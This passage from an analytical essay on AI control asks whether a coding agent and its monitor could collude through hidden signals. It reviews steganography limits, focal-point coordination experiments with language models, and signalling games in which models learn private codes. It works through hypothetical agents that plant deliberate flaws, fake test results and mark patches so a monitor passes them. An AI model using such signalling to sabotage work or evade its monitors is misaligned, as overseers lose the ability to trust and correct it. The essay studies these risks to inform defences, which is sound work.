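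### What a model writing unaided lacks

These are the capacities of specially written programs. In Yan and Murawaki's scheme, both parties need the same key, model and preceding text, and they must agree on the message's length beforehand. The sender must also control how the software samples tokens. An agent that simply writes a note doesn't have that control, and it may not be able to read its own probabilities accurately or do the necessary arithmetic while writing.

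Even purpose-built programs run into practical problems. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. One recurring problem is that the receiver may split the text into different tokens from the sender's, which corrupts the message. They conclude that no method yet combines unchanged probabilities, guaranteed error-free recovery and low computing requirements. They also report a shift towards methods that need less access to the model's internals, so a sender may not always need full control of the model.

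*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes another theoretically perfect method, in which the sender produces ordinary texts until one happens to carry the message. The work doubles with every additional bit, so Ker notes that the payload would have to be very small. Even a one-bit message could take many drafts, however, if its mark must be rare enough in ordinary text to be strong evidence of a deliberate signal. On average, it would take 100 drafts to find a mark that appears by chance in 1 per cent of texts, and 10,000 to find one that appears in 0.01 per cent.

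### The square-root law

A different limit applies when a sender's alterations change the statistics of a text or image even slightly. Under the square-root law of steganographic capacity, the amount the sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the size of the cover, the object that contains the hidden message. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a sender who can hide *y* bits in one cover at a given risk of detection can hide only 2*y* bits in a cover four times as large at the same risk. The safe payload per unit of cover is then half as large.

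Coin tosses show why. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. A sender who secretly changes 50 tails to heads will probably escape notice, but one who changes 500 will not. In a million tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half by about 500, so 500 changes are much harder to notice. The sender can hide ten times as many changes in a hundred times as many tosses.

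Ker states the law in terms of a payload of *m* bits and a cover of *n* elements. If *m*/√*n* grows without limit, some detector becomes almost perfectly accurate. If *m*/√*n* shrinks towards zero, every detector becomes little better than guessing. His simplest proof assumes that the cover's elements are independent, which is not true of words. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for sequences in which each element depends on the one before, but still assumes that the sender's changes are independent.

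Most of the experimental support comes from images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) found close agreement with the law using three ways of hiding data and four detectors. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated the test with newer methods on two sets of nearly 10,000 images each, and the law still appeared to hold. For text, *OD-Stega* (2024) reports that detectors found hidden content more easily in texts of 100 tokens than in texts of 25, because small departures from normal wording accumulated. The longer texts also carried more hidden data, so this result is consistent with the law's prediction that long messages are easier to detect, but it does not test what happens when the message stays short.

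The law does not apply to perfect schemes such as Yan and Murawaki's, where capacity grows in direct proportion to the length of the text. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) says to take the law with a "pinch of salt", because some other models of steganography also allow the payload to grow in proportion to the cover. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives a limit slightly above the square root for typical schemes, since altering about √*n* symbols can hide a message of about √*n* log *n* bits.

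### What the law implies for very small messages

The square-root law works against a sender with a long message but favours one with a single short message. If the payload stays at ten bits while the text grows, *m*/√*n* shrinks and detection becomes harder. Vlasov expected this for a fixed payload in increasingly large images, and reports that her results matched.

The advantage reverses if the agent keeps marking patches. The law originally described a payload spread over many separate objects and a detector that combines the evidence from all of them, and the software company's patches are such a collection. If the agent marks one patch in every 1,000, the number of marks grows in proportion to the number of patches, while the random variation in accidental marks grows only with the square root of that number. The mark that appears by accident in 1 per cent of patches escaped notice in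 10,000 patches but would be conspicuous in a million. The engineers would expect about 10,000 accidental marks, give or take 100, and would find about 1,000 more. An agent that wants one flaw in the product may therefore escape a check that would expose a long campaign of sabotage.

A longer text can also make a hidden message easier to destroy. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) finds that, for channels without a secret key, the number of errors a warden needs to introduce to disrupt the channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If the text becomes four times as long, the warden needs at most roughly twice as many errors.

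Another theoretical result says little about messages of a few bits. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a text. Suppose a sender rewrites a text *M*₁ as *M*₂, keeping its meaning and hiding a payload *P*. Shportko shows that

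K(*M*₂) ≥ K(*M*₁) + K(*P*) − O(log *n*)

where *n* is the combined length of the messages. Hiding a payload therefore makes the text more complex, which might give it away. But the last term stands for an allowance that can grow with the logarithm of the length. For messages totalling 1,000 characters, log₂ *n* is already about 10, before multiplication by an unknown constant. This allowance could cancel out the whole cost of a one-bit or ten-bit payload.

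Complexity cannot be computed exactly, so Shportko tested a substitute based on how predictable the text is to language models. In 300 paired samples, the hidden payload produced a clear average difference in this score (t = 5.11), an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations (5.11/√300). If the differences follow a bell curve, the score would move in the expected direction in only about 62 per cent of pairs, so it is weak evidence about any single text.

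### What a test of inability must show

If the monitor only decides whether to pass or flag, a defender of the inability argument needs to show that the agent cannot make even one usable distinction. A distinction is usable only if the agent can produce it when needed, the monitor can recognise it, it occurs by accident rarely enough to be convincing, and the overseer doesn't notice it. Models' failure to hide 16 digits or disguise a calculation is not enough to show that the agent can't do this.

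A mark can be convincing even if the agent often fails to include it. Suppose the agent manages to include the 0.01 per cent mark in only one of every four deliberately flawed patches. When the mark does appear, the monitor can still be 71 per cent confident that the flaw is intended, compared with 91 per cent if the agent always included it. But an otherwise honest monitor will flag the other three patches if it sees their flaws, so an agent that can't signal reliably may have good reason not to try.

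Measuring how often a feature appears by accident takes many ordinary texts. If it appears in none of *n* texts, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Establishing a rate below 0.01 per cent would therefore take about 30,000 texts without a single occurrence. Tailor and colleagues found no accidental messages in 1,500 texts, which establishes, with the same confidence, only a rate below 0.2 per cent. If the rate were 0.2 per cent and one patch in 1,000 had a deliberate flaw, the monitor could be only 33 per cent confident that a flaw was deliberate. The messages in that search probably occur by accident much less often, but the sample is too small to show it.

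Proving that no usable distinction exists is harder still, because the agent may choose from a huge number of features. If a model fails to use a code it was given, that rules out only that code, for that model, under those conditions. The defender needs a broader result, for example that models cannot reliably control any feature rare enough to convince the monitor, or that overseers can count all the features models do control.

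### Tasks that need more than one distinction

A single mark is enough when only the decision is left to settle. If the agent has written a flawed patch and the monitor is about to score it, the mark only has to indicate that the flaw is deliberate. The monitor doesn't need to know the flaw's purpose, but it must interpret the mark as the agent intended, and no amount of steganographic capacity guarantees that it will.

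Choosing a time or a target takes more bits. To name one day in the next 30 and one of 50 files, an agent needs about 10.5 bits if all the options are equally likely, which is still fewer than the 33 bits that some models may have hidden in Karpov's preliminary test. A plan with 20 steps and 50 options for each would take about 113 bits. If the receiver decoded each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would recover the whole plan only 36 per cent of the time. Evidence that models fail at long messages is therefore much more reassuring about joint planning than about a monitor that passes a single patch.

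Adding monitors also makes collusion harder. If a patch must pass five monitors and each independently recognises the mark 90 per cent of the time, all five will recognise it only 59 per cent of the time. The message doesn't get longer, because the agent can send the same mark to all of them, but one monitor that misses it or refuses to cooperate is enough to expose the flaw.

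## Can the two coordinate without ever agreeing on a code?

A mark in the agent's note is useless if the monitor doesn't know what it means. The software company's agent and monitor may have communicated only through patches that the engineers can read, so they would have had no chance to agree on a code in private. Focal points, which are options that stand out to both parties independently, might let them coordinate without one.

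### How people match without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of coordinating without communication in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City whom they couldn't contact. Any time and place would work if both chose it, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Schelling argued that each person looks for the choice the other will expect them to make, and that the station is prominent enough for both to choose it.

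Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied this ability in pure coordination games, where players want only to match and every match has the same payoff. With five options, there are five equally good outcomes, and ordinary game theory gives no reason to expect one over another. People still match often when one option's label stands out.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested how people coordinate their choices. Their experiments, with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, used multiple-choice questions under three instructions. Under "pick", a participant chose an option. Under "guess", the participant tried to name the option a randomly assigned partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option. Comparing the results shows how much of the matching comes from similar tastes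 and how much from an effort to match.

Bardsley and colleagues used the games to compare two theories. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player predicts which option others would choose without much thought and chooses the same one. In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would work best for the pair if both followed it. Suppose the options are four famous holiday islands and a motorway service station. Hardly anyone would be inclined to pick the service station, so a player who predicts other people's inclinations will avoid it. A team reasoner may choose it, because "take the odd one out" leads to a single answer and "take the nicest island" does not. One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so neither theory fully explains how people choose.

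### A score for matching

The coordination index is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. If *n* players answer a question and *n*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

CI = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten players face five options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of players. Of these, 6 × 5 = 30 match on the first option and 3 × 2 = 6 on the second, so the index is 36/90 = 0.40.

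Matching is easier with fewer options, so researchers also multiply the index by the number of options, *m*, to get the normalised coordination index, NCI = *m* × CI. The ten players score 5 × 0.40 = 2.0. Players who choose at random average about 1 however many options there are, and players who all agree score *m*.

### Language models in the same games

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the 14 questions from Amsterdam and the 14 from Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. The instructions for guessing and coordinating described the model's partner as another language model. The main results come from seven open-weight models: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. Appendices cover GPT-5.4,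 two versions of Gemini and smaller models.

When the task was only to pick an answer, the seven models together matched more often than people did. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess or to coordinate. Under those two instructions, they stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions.

One of the widest gaps between people and models came from a question asking them to choose a prize from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. On another question, people trying to match mostly chose Florida from a list of four American states and Ontario, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When people had to guess a partner's choice from a list of five years, they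 leaned towards 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime on the list.

Models from one family agreed with one another more than the mixed group did. Aharon and colleagues report these average scores for the three Llama models and the two Qwen models:

| Questions | Group | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
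| Amsterdam | Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

These figures do not match the paper's commentary, according to which people still did better than the single-family groups at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. In the table, Llama does better than people on both, and Qwen trails them only on coordinating, by 0.04. The gain within a family is a clearer result than the comparison with people.

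The order of the options may also have raised the models' scores. A model that always takes the first of five options will choose at most three different answers across three orderings. Pooling its 90 answers then gives a score of at least 1.6, well above the chance level of 1, even though its choices don't depend on which option stands out. This could explain part of the models' lead at picking. The agreement could still be useful to an agent and a monitor, because both read the same patch in the same order.

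Aharon and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models from low to medium or high did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option anyway. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, high reasoning effort led it to 1978, the year the city's football club won the league, and to red, the club's colour. A model that thinks for longer can find more reasons for an option to stand out, and its partner may find different ones.

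Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict, which may be closer to the situation of an agent and a monitor. Two players see discs of different values on a board, and each secretly assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When GPT-oss played against the recorded choices of university students, the two sides together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 when students played one another. A simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player earned about 66. Under the basic instructions, the larger GPT-oss model earned no more for itself than the smaller one, but its human partner's average rose from 18.8 to 32.0. The larger model was better at leaving its partner the discs the partner expected to get. Players with partly conflicting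 interests can therefore coordinate tacitly if both see an obvious way to divide the gains.

### Matching out of habit

People's Nottingham score rose from 1.20 when picking to 2.18 when coordinating. Llama's rose only from 2.21 to 2.50, and Qwen's from 1.99 to 2.14. On the prize question, the seven models' score was slightly higher when they were picking than when they were trying to match. The models agree mainly because they have similar habits, and telling them to coordinate adds little.

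Habits make poor secret signals because they also show up in ordinary notes. Suppose two copies of a model would both choose a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time when trying to match, but would also use it in 60 per cent of ordinary notes. The copies will often match, but seeing the phrase multiplies the odds of a deliberate flaw by only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. That is 0.2 bits of evidence, and the monitor needs about ten bits to reach even odds.

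The agent therefore needs an option that stands out as a signal but rarely occurs when no signal is intended, like the service station among the islands. It can find such options through team reasoning, whereas copying other players' inclinations leads back to the habitual ones. When people in Amsterdam tried to coordinate, they shifted towards such options, choosing the only one that lacked a property the others shared.

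The models could do something similar with a hint. When the instructions recommended an option unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They scored 4.96 out of 5 at picking and 4.75 at guessing, but only 2.86 at coordinating, roughly the same as people managed without a hint. The hint also made "win nothing" their most common choice on the question about prizes. The models can recognise an odd option, but in these games they didn't reliably choose one without the hint, which nobody at the software company would give to the agent and the monitor.

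The hint also changed which option the models converged on, which makes focal points less dependable between an agent and a monitor, even when the two are copies of the same model. All the models in each comparison received the same instructions, but the company tells its agent to fix a bug and its monitor to look for anything suspicious. A phrase that stands out during one task may not stand out during the other.

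### From five options to an open choice

In the Amsterdam and Nottingham games, the researchers supplied the options, and both players knew they were playing. The agent and the monitor would have to settle much more for themselves, including what sort of feature to use, where to put it, whether its presence or its absence means "deliberate", and whether the other party is looking for a signal. If two models made the same choice 80 per cent of the time on each of five independent decisions, they would agree on all five 33 per cent of the time. If they made the same choice 50 per cent of the time, that would fall to about 3 per cent.

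People sometimes coordinate better without a list of options, perhaps because a famous answer comes to mind that the list would have left out. Agreeing on something with many parts is harder. In tests by Motwani and colleagues, copies of GPT-4 often named the same number but seldom agreed on a multi-step coding scheme.

Aharon and colleagues included one task without a list. Models looked at terrain maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and marked the spot where each hiker was most likely to have been found. The models were given four different instructions to consider salient features of the landscape, and the best one reduced the average error across all searches by only 11 metres. It helped more where GPT-5.5 had classified the true location as salient, cutting the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. This is weak evidence about coordination because the hikers were not trying to match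 the models' answers, but it does show that a model's sense of what stands out can be far too coarse for a task that requires a precise answer.

Unlike players in these games, the monitor doesn't have to choose its sign before seeing the agent's. It can read the note and check for anything that a similar model might have used as a sign. If it can identify ten possible signs, the agent may use any of them.

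But a longer list produces more false alarms. Suppose each of the ten signs appears by accident in 0.01 per cent of ordinary notes. About 0.1 per cent of ordinary notes will then contain at least one. If one patch in 1,000 has a deliberate flaw, a marked patch has only a 50 per cent chance of being deliberately flawed when the monitor accepts any of the ten signs, compared with 91 per cent when it accepts only the sign the agent uses.

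Mistakes are also worse for the agent than for players in the games, who simply win nothing if they fail to match. If the monitor misses the agent's signal and notices the flaw, it will flag the patch. With the payoffs in the earlier example, sending the signal is worthwhile only if it works more than 57 per cent of the time. The Nottingham questions that Aharon and colleagues describe have five options each. If all 14 do, Llama's score of 2.50 means that two answers matched about half the time, which would not be enough even if the monitor were certain to cooperate.

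### What focal points cannot replace

A focal point could give the agent and the monitor a shared reading of the signal, which is the third condition for collusion. They would still have to send and receive the signal correctly (the fifth condition) and escape the overseer's notice (the seventh). The models in the coordination games stated their choices openly, and choosing "Saturday night" from a list takes no steganographic skill. But an agent that has settled on a rare pattern of wording must produce it when needed, keep it out of other notes and make the result read naturally.

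For very short messages, settling on the same sign may be harder than writing it. Gemini 3.5 Flash hid four bits without an error when Tailor and colleagues supplied the code, while the Llama and Qwen models gave matching answers about half the time or less, even when researchers supplied the options. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that defenders of the inability argument have been measuring the easier half of the problem.

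### A third copy can look for the same sign

A sign that stands out to both the agent and the monitor is likely to stand out to another copy of the same model, which the overseer can run. The engineers could give that copy the kind of patch the agent writes and ask it many times what would stand out as a signal.

Suppose a model picks one sign 60 per cent of the time, a second 30 per cent and a third 10 per cent. An agent and a monitor that each choose this way independently will match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If the engineers ask ten fresh copies and list every answer, the list will include the agent's sign about 96 per cent of the time. The monitor could draw up the same list, but each sign it adds makes its own decision less certain, whereas the engineers only have more patches to read.

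Reading only the patches that carry a predicted mark would be efficient. In the earlier example, engineers who only counted marks could not detect the agent's ten deliberate ones among about 100 accidental ones in 10,000 patches. If they had predicted the mark, they could have read the roughly 110 patches that carried it, including all ten bad ones. A random 5 per cent sample would require them to read 500 patches and would contain, on average, 0.5 bad patches.

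A focal point cannot replace the secret key that provably secure steganography schemes depend on. If two copies of a model independently choose the same key because it stands out, a third copy can choose it too. Shared training helps the pair agree on a key but does not keep it secret from anyone who has access to the same model.

The agent could try to avoid obvious signs, but that would make it harder for the monitor to guess which sign to look for. If the agent picked one of 20 signs at random, a monitor expecting a particular one would be right 5 per cent of the time. The engineers could check for all of them with a list of 20.

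This defence depends on the third copy giving an informative answer. If the model tends to collude, the copy might withhold the sign when it can tell that the engineers are investigating. The engineers could disguise the question as a matching game, but the new context might produce a different focal point, just as the researchers' hint did. The agent and the monitor might also have information that a fresh copy lacks, such as a memory of how the monitor scored earlier patches. The sign could then get its meaning from feedback rather than from standing out in advance.

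The engineers' intuition is a poor substitute for the third copy. Aharon and colleagues pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and compared the score with that of people alone. On the Nottingham questions, under the instruction to coordinate, pooling lowered the score from 2.18 to 1.31. If half the pool was human, about half of its pairs joined a person to the model and a quarter joined two people. For the score to fall that far, the mixed pairs must have matched at roughly the chance rate or below it. An engineer who looks for the signs that a person would choose may therefore miss the ones that the models choose.

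### Monitors from the same family

Aharon and colleagues give a theoretical reason why related models should agree more. If two players rank the options' prominence the same way, a focal point exists as long as something breaks ties for both of them. If each player finds a different option most prominent, there may be no focal point. Players with different rankings can still converge when both recognise a structure in the options, such as one option that differs from several interchangeable ones.

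A monitor from the agent's own family is therefore more likely to correctly read a sign the two never agreed on, and an identical copy is probably more likely still. The Llama and Qwen groups in the experiment contained different versions of each model, so their scores may understate how often exact copies agree. But much of the gain within a family comes from shared habits that also appear in ordinary notes, so higher agreement does not by itself mean the models have a better signal.

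Buying the monitor from another developer should reduce accidental agreement, but it can't rule out a sign odd enough to stand out to both models. Prediction also takes slightly more work, because the engineers would have to question copies of both models and look for signs that appear on both lists. If the company uses one model family for both jobs, it should assume the pair may already share a reading, and should run the third copy itself before relying on the lack of an agreed code.

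## Can a shared meaning form through repeated interaction?

Focal points matter most for the first patch, when the agent and the monitor have no other basis for coordinating. After that, they may have a record of what has worked. If the agent's wording varies with what it knows, and the monitor learns whether it has read that wording correctly, they could develop a shared meaning by trial and error.

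### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic case in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the state of the world but cannot act on it, and a receiver can act but sees only the sender's signal. Each state has one right action, and both players gain if the receiver takes it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, note that Lewis began with simple codes such as Paul Revere's lanterns, "one if by land, two if by sea". The reverse code would have worked just as well if everyone had used it.

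Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one that lasts because nobody gains by deviating while the others conform. A convention doesn't have to begin with an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's example of two men in a boat who come to row in time without promising each other anything. It also cites Bertrand Russell's remark that a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" could hardly have met and agreed to call a cow a cow.

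Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. *Signals* (2010), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, showed that simple reinforcement can also produce a convention. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes this process using urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls labelled with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls labelled with actions. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and takes the action on the ball. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew, which doesn't require knowing that a code is forming. If there are two states, two signals and two actions, and every urn starts with one ball of each kind, then after one success each player has a 2/3 chance of repeating its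 part. The chance of success the next time that state occurs rises from 50 to 61 per cent.

The process can also stall at an imperfect code, for example if the sender uses one signal for two states. Huttegger (2007) found that imperfect codes can evolve too but that, unlike perfect codes, they can be dislodged by random drift.

### Four states and four signals

With four states and four signals, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that give each state its own signal. A sender and a receiver who each choose one of these codes at random will agree on one state in four on average, for a success rate of 25 per cent.

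Suppose the sender keeps to one code and the receiver has to work it out. Identifying one of 24 equally likely codes takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. If the receiver learns only whether each guess was right, a round gives it at most one bit, so it needs at least five rounds to guarantee that it identifies the code. A lucky receiver can finish in three, because three correct guesses about different signals determine the fourth. The first guess gives only about 0.8 bits, because it is wrong three times out of four.

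A receiver can do well before it knows the whole code. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected accuracy of two learning strategies when states occur at random. A receiver that learns each signal separately reaches 50 per cent after four rounds and 71 per cent after eight. A receiver that also uses the fact that no two signals share a meaning reaches 71 per cent after four rounds and 97 per cent after eight.

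The software company's monitor only needs to distinguish deliberate flaws from everything else. With two states and two signals, there are only two possible codes, and one round of feedback is enough to identify which one is in use. But this assumes the monitor already knows which feature of the note is the signal.

### Language models in the game

Dineen and colleagues had pairs of language models play the four-state game. The sender saw one of four private values and chose one of four prepared summaries of a public inspection report, which gave the same content in different words. The receiver saw the chosen summary and guessed the value. Both then learned only whether the guess was right, so after a mistake the receiver was not told the correct value and the sender was not told the guess. The researchers shuffled the summaries every round so that a summary's place in the list could not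 serve as a stable code.

The researchers told the sender that the value was confidential and told both models to maximise a team score, without explaining how the score was calculated. Nobody gave the models a code. The models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed, so the models could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

Nine pairings of models each played 15 games of 24 rounds. In tests afterwards, six of the nine pairings identified the value more often than chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95 per cent of the time when it played both roles. Success also depended on which model sent the messages and which read them. Sol learned to read messages from Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet gave the same guess in every final test.

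To check that the wording carried the meaning, the researchers took games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver and replaced some of the final messages with sentences Sonnet had chosen for other values. When the new sentence differed from the original, Sol guessed the new sentence's value 74 per cent of the time and the true value 8 per cent of the time. In another experiment, where senders wrote their own messages and a detector screened them, some pairings also learned to communicate well above chance.

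### Expectations, feedback and memory

Shared expectations, or focal points, can help a pair settle on a meaning sooner, but they are not necessary. In separate games that openly allowed signalling, Dineen and colleagues used four sentences about the weather, which copies of Sol tended to order from clear skies to thunderstorms. When the sender followed that order, a fresh receiver identified every value before any feedback. When the sender used a conflicting order, the receiver got every value wrong at first, but feedback had corrected this by round eight. With sentences about inspections, which have no obvious order, the receiver started at about chance and learned roughly as fast as the better of the two calculated strategies.

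They matter more when there are many possible signals. With 16 sentences in an unexpected order, accuracy rose from 3 to 69 per cent over 24 rounds. With 64 sentences, it rose only from 0 to 3 per cent, because most of the sentences never came up and the receiver had no feedback on them.

Dineen and colleagues also removed feedback or memory to see whether the pairs still learned. These are the results after 24 rounds:

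| Sender and receiver | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | Both keep their histories | 95% |
| Sol and Sol | Sender's history cleared | 39% |
| Sol and Sol | Receiver's history cleared | 25% |
| Sol and Sol, continued from round 8 | Feedback continues | 88% |
| Sol and Sol, continued from round 8 | Feedback stops | 58% |
| Sonnet and Sol | Feedback throughout | 65% |
| Sonnet and Sol | No feedback | 25% |

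The games that continued from round eight began at 54 per cent, so they improved little without further feedback. In another comparison between Sonnet and Sol, accuracy fell to chance when scores drawn from earlier rounds replaced the true feedback.

Clearing the receiver's history disrupted communication more than clearing the sender's. Without a history, Sol as sender still chose the same sentence for one of the four values in 79 of 80 tests, and the receiver could learn what that sentence meant. A monitor that keeps its history might therefore learn to interpret an agent that starts afresh with each patch, if the agent's wording is consistent.

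The meaning was largely specific to the pair that had developed it. When Sol read Sonnet's messages with the history of a different game, it identified the value only 33 per cent of the time. A third copy of the model would need the pair's records to reconstruct a meaning learned this way, though it might predict a focal point without them. In the games between Sonnet and Sol, a simple program decoded 61 per cent of the final messages, almost as many as the receiver, by giving each sentence the meaning most often confirmed in the receiver's history.

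### Other forms of memory

Models with memory can still fail to form a stable code. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds with eight objects. The receiver chose among four candidates each time, so chance was again 25 per cent. This setting was easier in two respects, because the instructions told the models to develop a code and both models saw the correct object after every round. With 25 possible messages, models that kept a private notebook reached 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for models that saw only the last 20 rounds. With eight messages for the eight objects, both groups averaged 54 per cent. If the sender gave two objects the same message early in the game, the pair rarely repaired the mistake. Some senders with notebooks later gave old messages new meanings, so the receiver was misled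 by what it had seen in earlier rounds. Talebirad and colleagues used one small model and few repetitions, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

A model's instructions can also serve as its memory. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, paired GLM-5 as sender with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver, two models from different developers. The pair had to communicate about 4,096 objects, with eight candidates in each round and only a shared right-or-wrong signal as feedback. When the models had only a record of the last 19 rounds to learn from, accuracy stayed at 25 per cent, below the 59 per cent that a receiver could reach by exploiting repeated patterns without knowing the code. Another model then rewrote the sender's and receiver's instructions separately, using each one's own scored rounds. Accuracy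 rose to 89 per cent, and it was 91 per cent when the researchers removed the record of past rounds.

The rewritten instructions contained the code in plain text, so an overseer could have read it. In a harder game, the same method barely worked until Anand and colleagues changed how the pair learned, and even then it succeeded in only some runs. Buying the monitor from a different developer therefore doesn't rule out a learned code, though these pairs needed a lot of help to learn one.

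Changing partners may not prevent a convention either. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each copy tried to choose the same name as its partner from a list of ten, and remembered its last five encounters. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one name within about 15 rounds. Matching names is easier than learning what a signal means, because each copy saw what its partner had chosen. But the result suggests that a company cannot rely on rotating its monitors to prevent conventions if each monitor keeps a memory of past work.

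### What remains of the inability argument

Karpov's tests of hidden messages required models to follow an unfamiliar code exactly. In Dineen and colleagues' game, the sender only has to be consistent enough for the receiver to notice the pattern. A model that handles supplied codes poorly might still develop a usable signal this way, so its failure on Karpov's tests is weaker evidence for premise 4, that current models lack the skill to signal unnoticed. Nobody has yet shown the same model failing at the first task and succeeding at the second, and Sol is newer than the GPT models Karpov tested.

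The sentence-choice game tests only part of that skill. The researchers wrote the four summaries, so the sender did not have to invent a signal or make it read naturally. The result is mainly evidence about the third condition for collusion, a shared reading of the signal. That condition looked like the harder problem when the pair had only focal points to rely on.

Sol's 95 per cent is also less useful when deliberate flaws are rare. Suppose the agent's wording correctly shows whether a flaw is deliberate 95 per cent of the time, and the monitor always reads it as intended. If one patch in 1,000 has a deliberate flaw, a patch whose wording signals one has only about a 2 per cent chance of having it. If the monitor can first narrow the search on its own to 21 flawed patches, including the deliberate one, the chance rises to 49 per cent. The pair would need a more reliable convention than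 the one in the experiment, or a monitor that acts on weak evidence.

### Which monitors could learn a code?

At the software company, the agent submits thousands of patches to the same monitor. Whether the monitor has any memory of them depends on how the company runs it. If the company starts a fresh copy for every patch, with fixed instructions and no access to earlier work, the monitor is like the receiver whose history the researchers cleared, and it cannot learn a code from experience. But even a fresh copy may have a form of memory if it can read the project's history, including the agent's old notes and the scores they received, or if the company regularly rewrites its instructions based on past results.

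Useful feedback is much harder to get. In the experiments, both models were told when the receiver had recovered the private value. The agent at the software company can see whether its patch passed, but an ordinary monitor is never told that a flaw was deliberate. At most, it is told whether the engineers agreed with its score. If the engineers find a deliberate flaw in a marked patch that the monitor passed, they will correct the score, and the monitor will learn to treat the mark as a warning. Lewis's game assumes that both players gain from the same action, but a saboteur and a monitor that gains only from accuracy do not.

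A few confirmed examples could be enough to identify the signal. Suppose it could be any of 1,000 features, each appearing by accident in 1 per cent of notes, and the agent includes the right one every time. After one confirmed example, about ten wrong features would still fit, and after two the expected number would be 0.1. At the software company, however, the engineers check 5 per cent of patches, so ten deliberate flaws would produce an average of 0.5 confirmed examples. Each check could also expose the agent.

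Different arrangements supply these conditions to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Monitor's memory | What the monitor learns about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh monitor for each patch, fixed instructions, no past records | None | Nothing |
| One monitor throughout a long task | Earlier steps of the task | Usually nothing |
| Monitor that studies past cases checked by engineers | Saved cases | Whether it caught the flaws |
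| Monitor whose instructions the company tunes to get more patches accepted | Its instructions | Whether patches went through |
| Models that review one another's work for a shared team score | Notes or past reviews | Whether the team succeeded |

The last two arrangements carry the most risk, for different reasons. Tuning a monitor to accept more patches makes it lenient with all of them, which the engineers can detect by planting flaws. A shared score could reward a monitor for being lenient only with particular bad work, if the team gains when that work gets through. For example, an agent might fake a test result to finish a task on time, and its reviewer might share the credit for finishing. If both remember earlier tasks, and the reviewer loses credit for passing other bad work, they have the same common interest, memory and feedback as the pairs in the experiments.

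## Will the skill grow quickly with scale and reinforcement learning?

If the software company clears its monitor's memory, the monitor loses any secret code it learned from past patches. A code learned in training is harder to remove because it is stored in the model's weights, which every fresh copy of the monitor would share. People who expect steganographic skill to grow quickly point to larger models and to reinforcement learning, which developers already use to improve models' reasoning.

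### How a reward can create a hidden signal

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to earn a high score. A hidden signal can emerge when the reward combines two terms:

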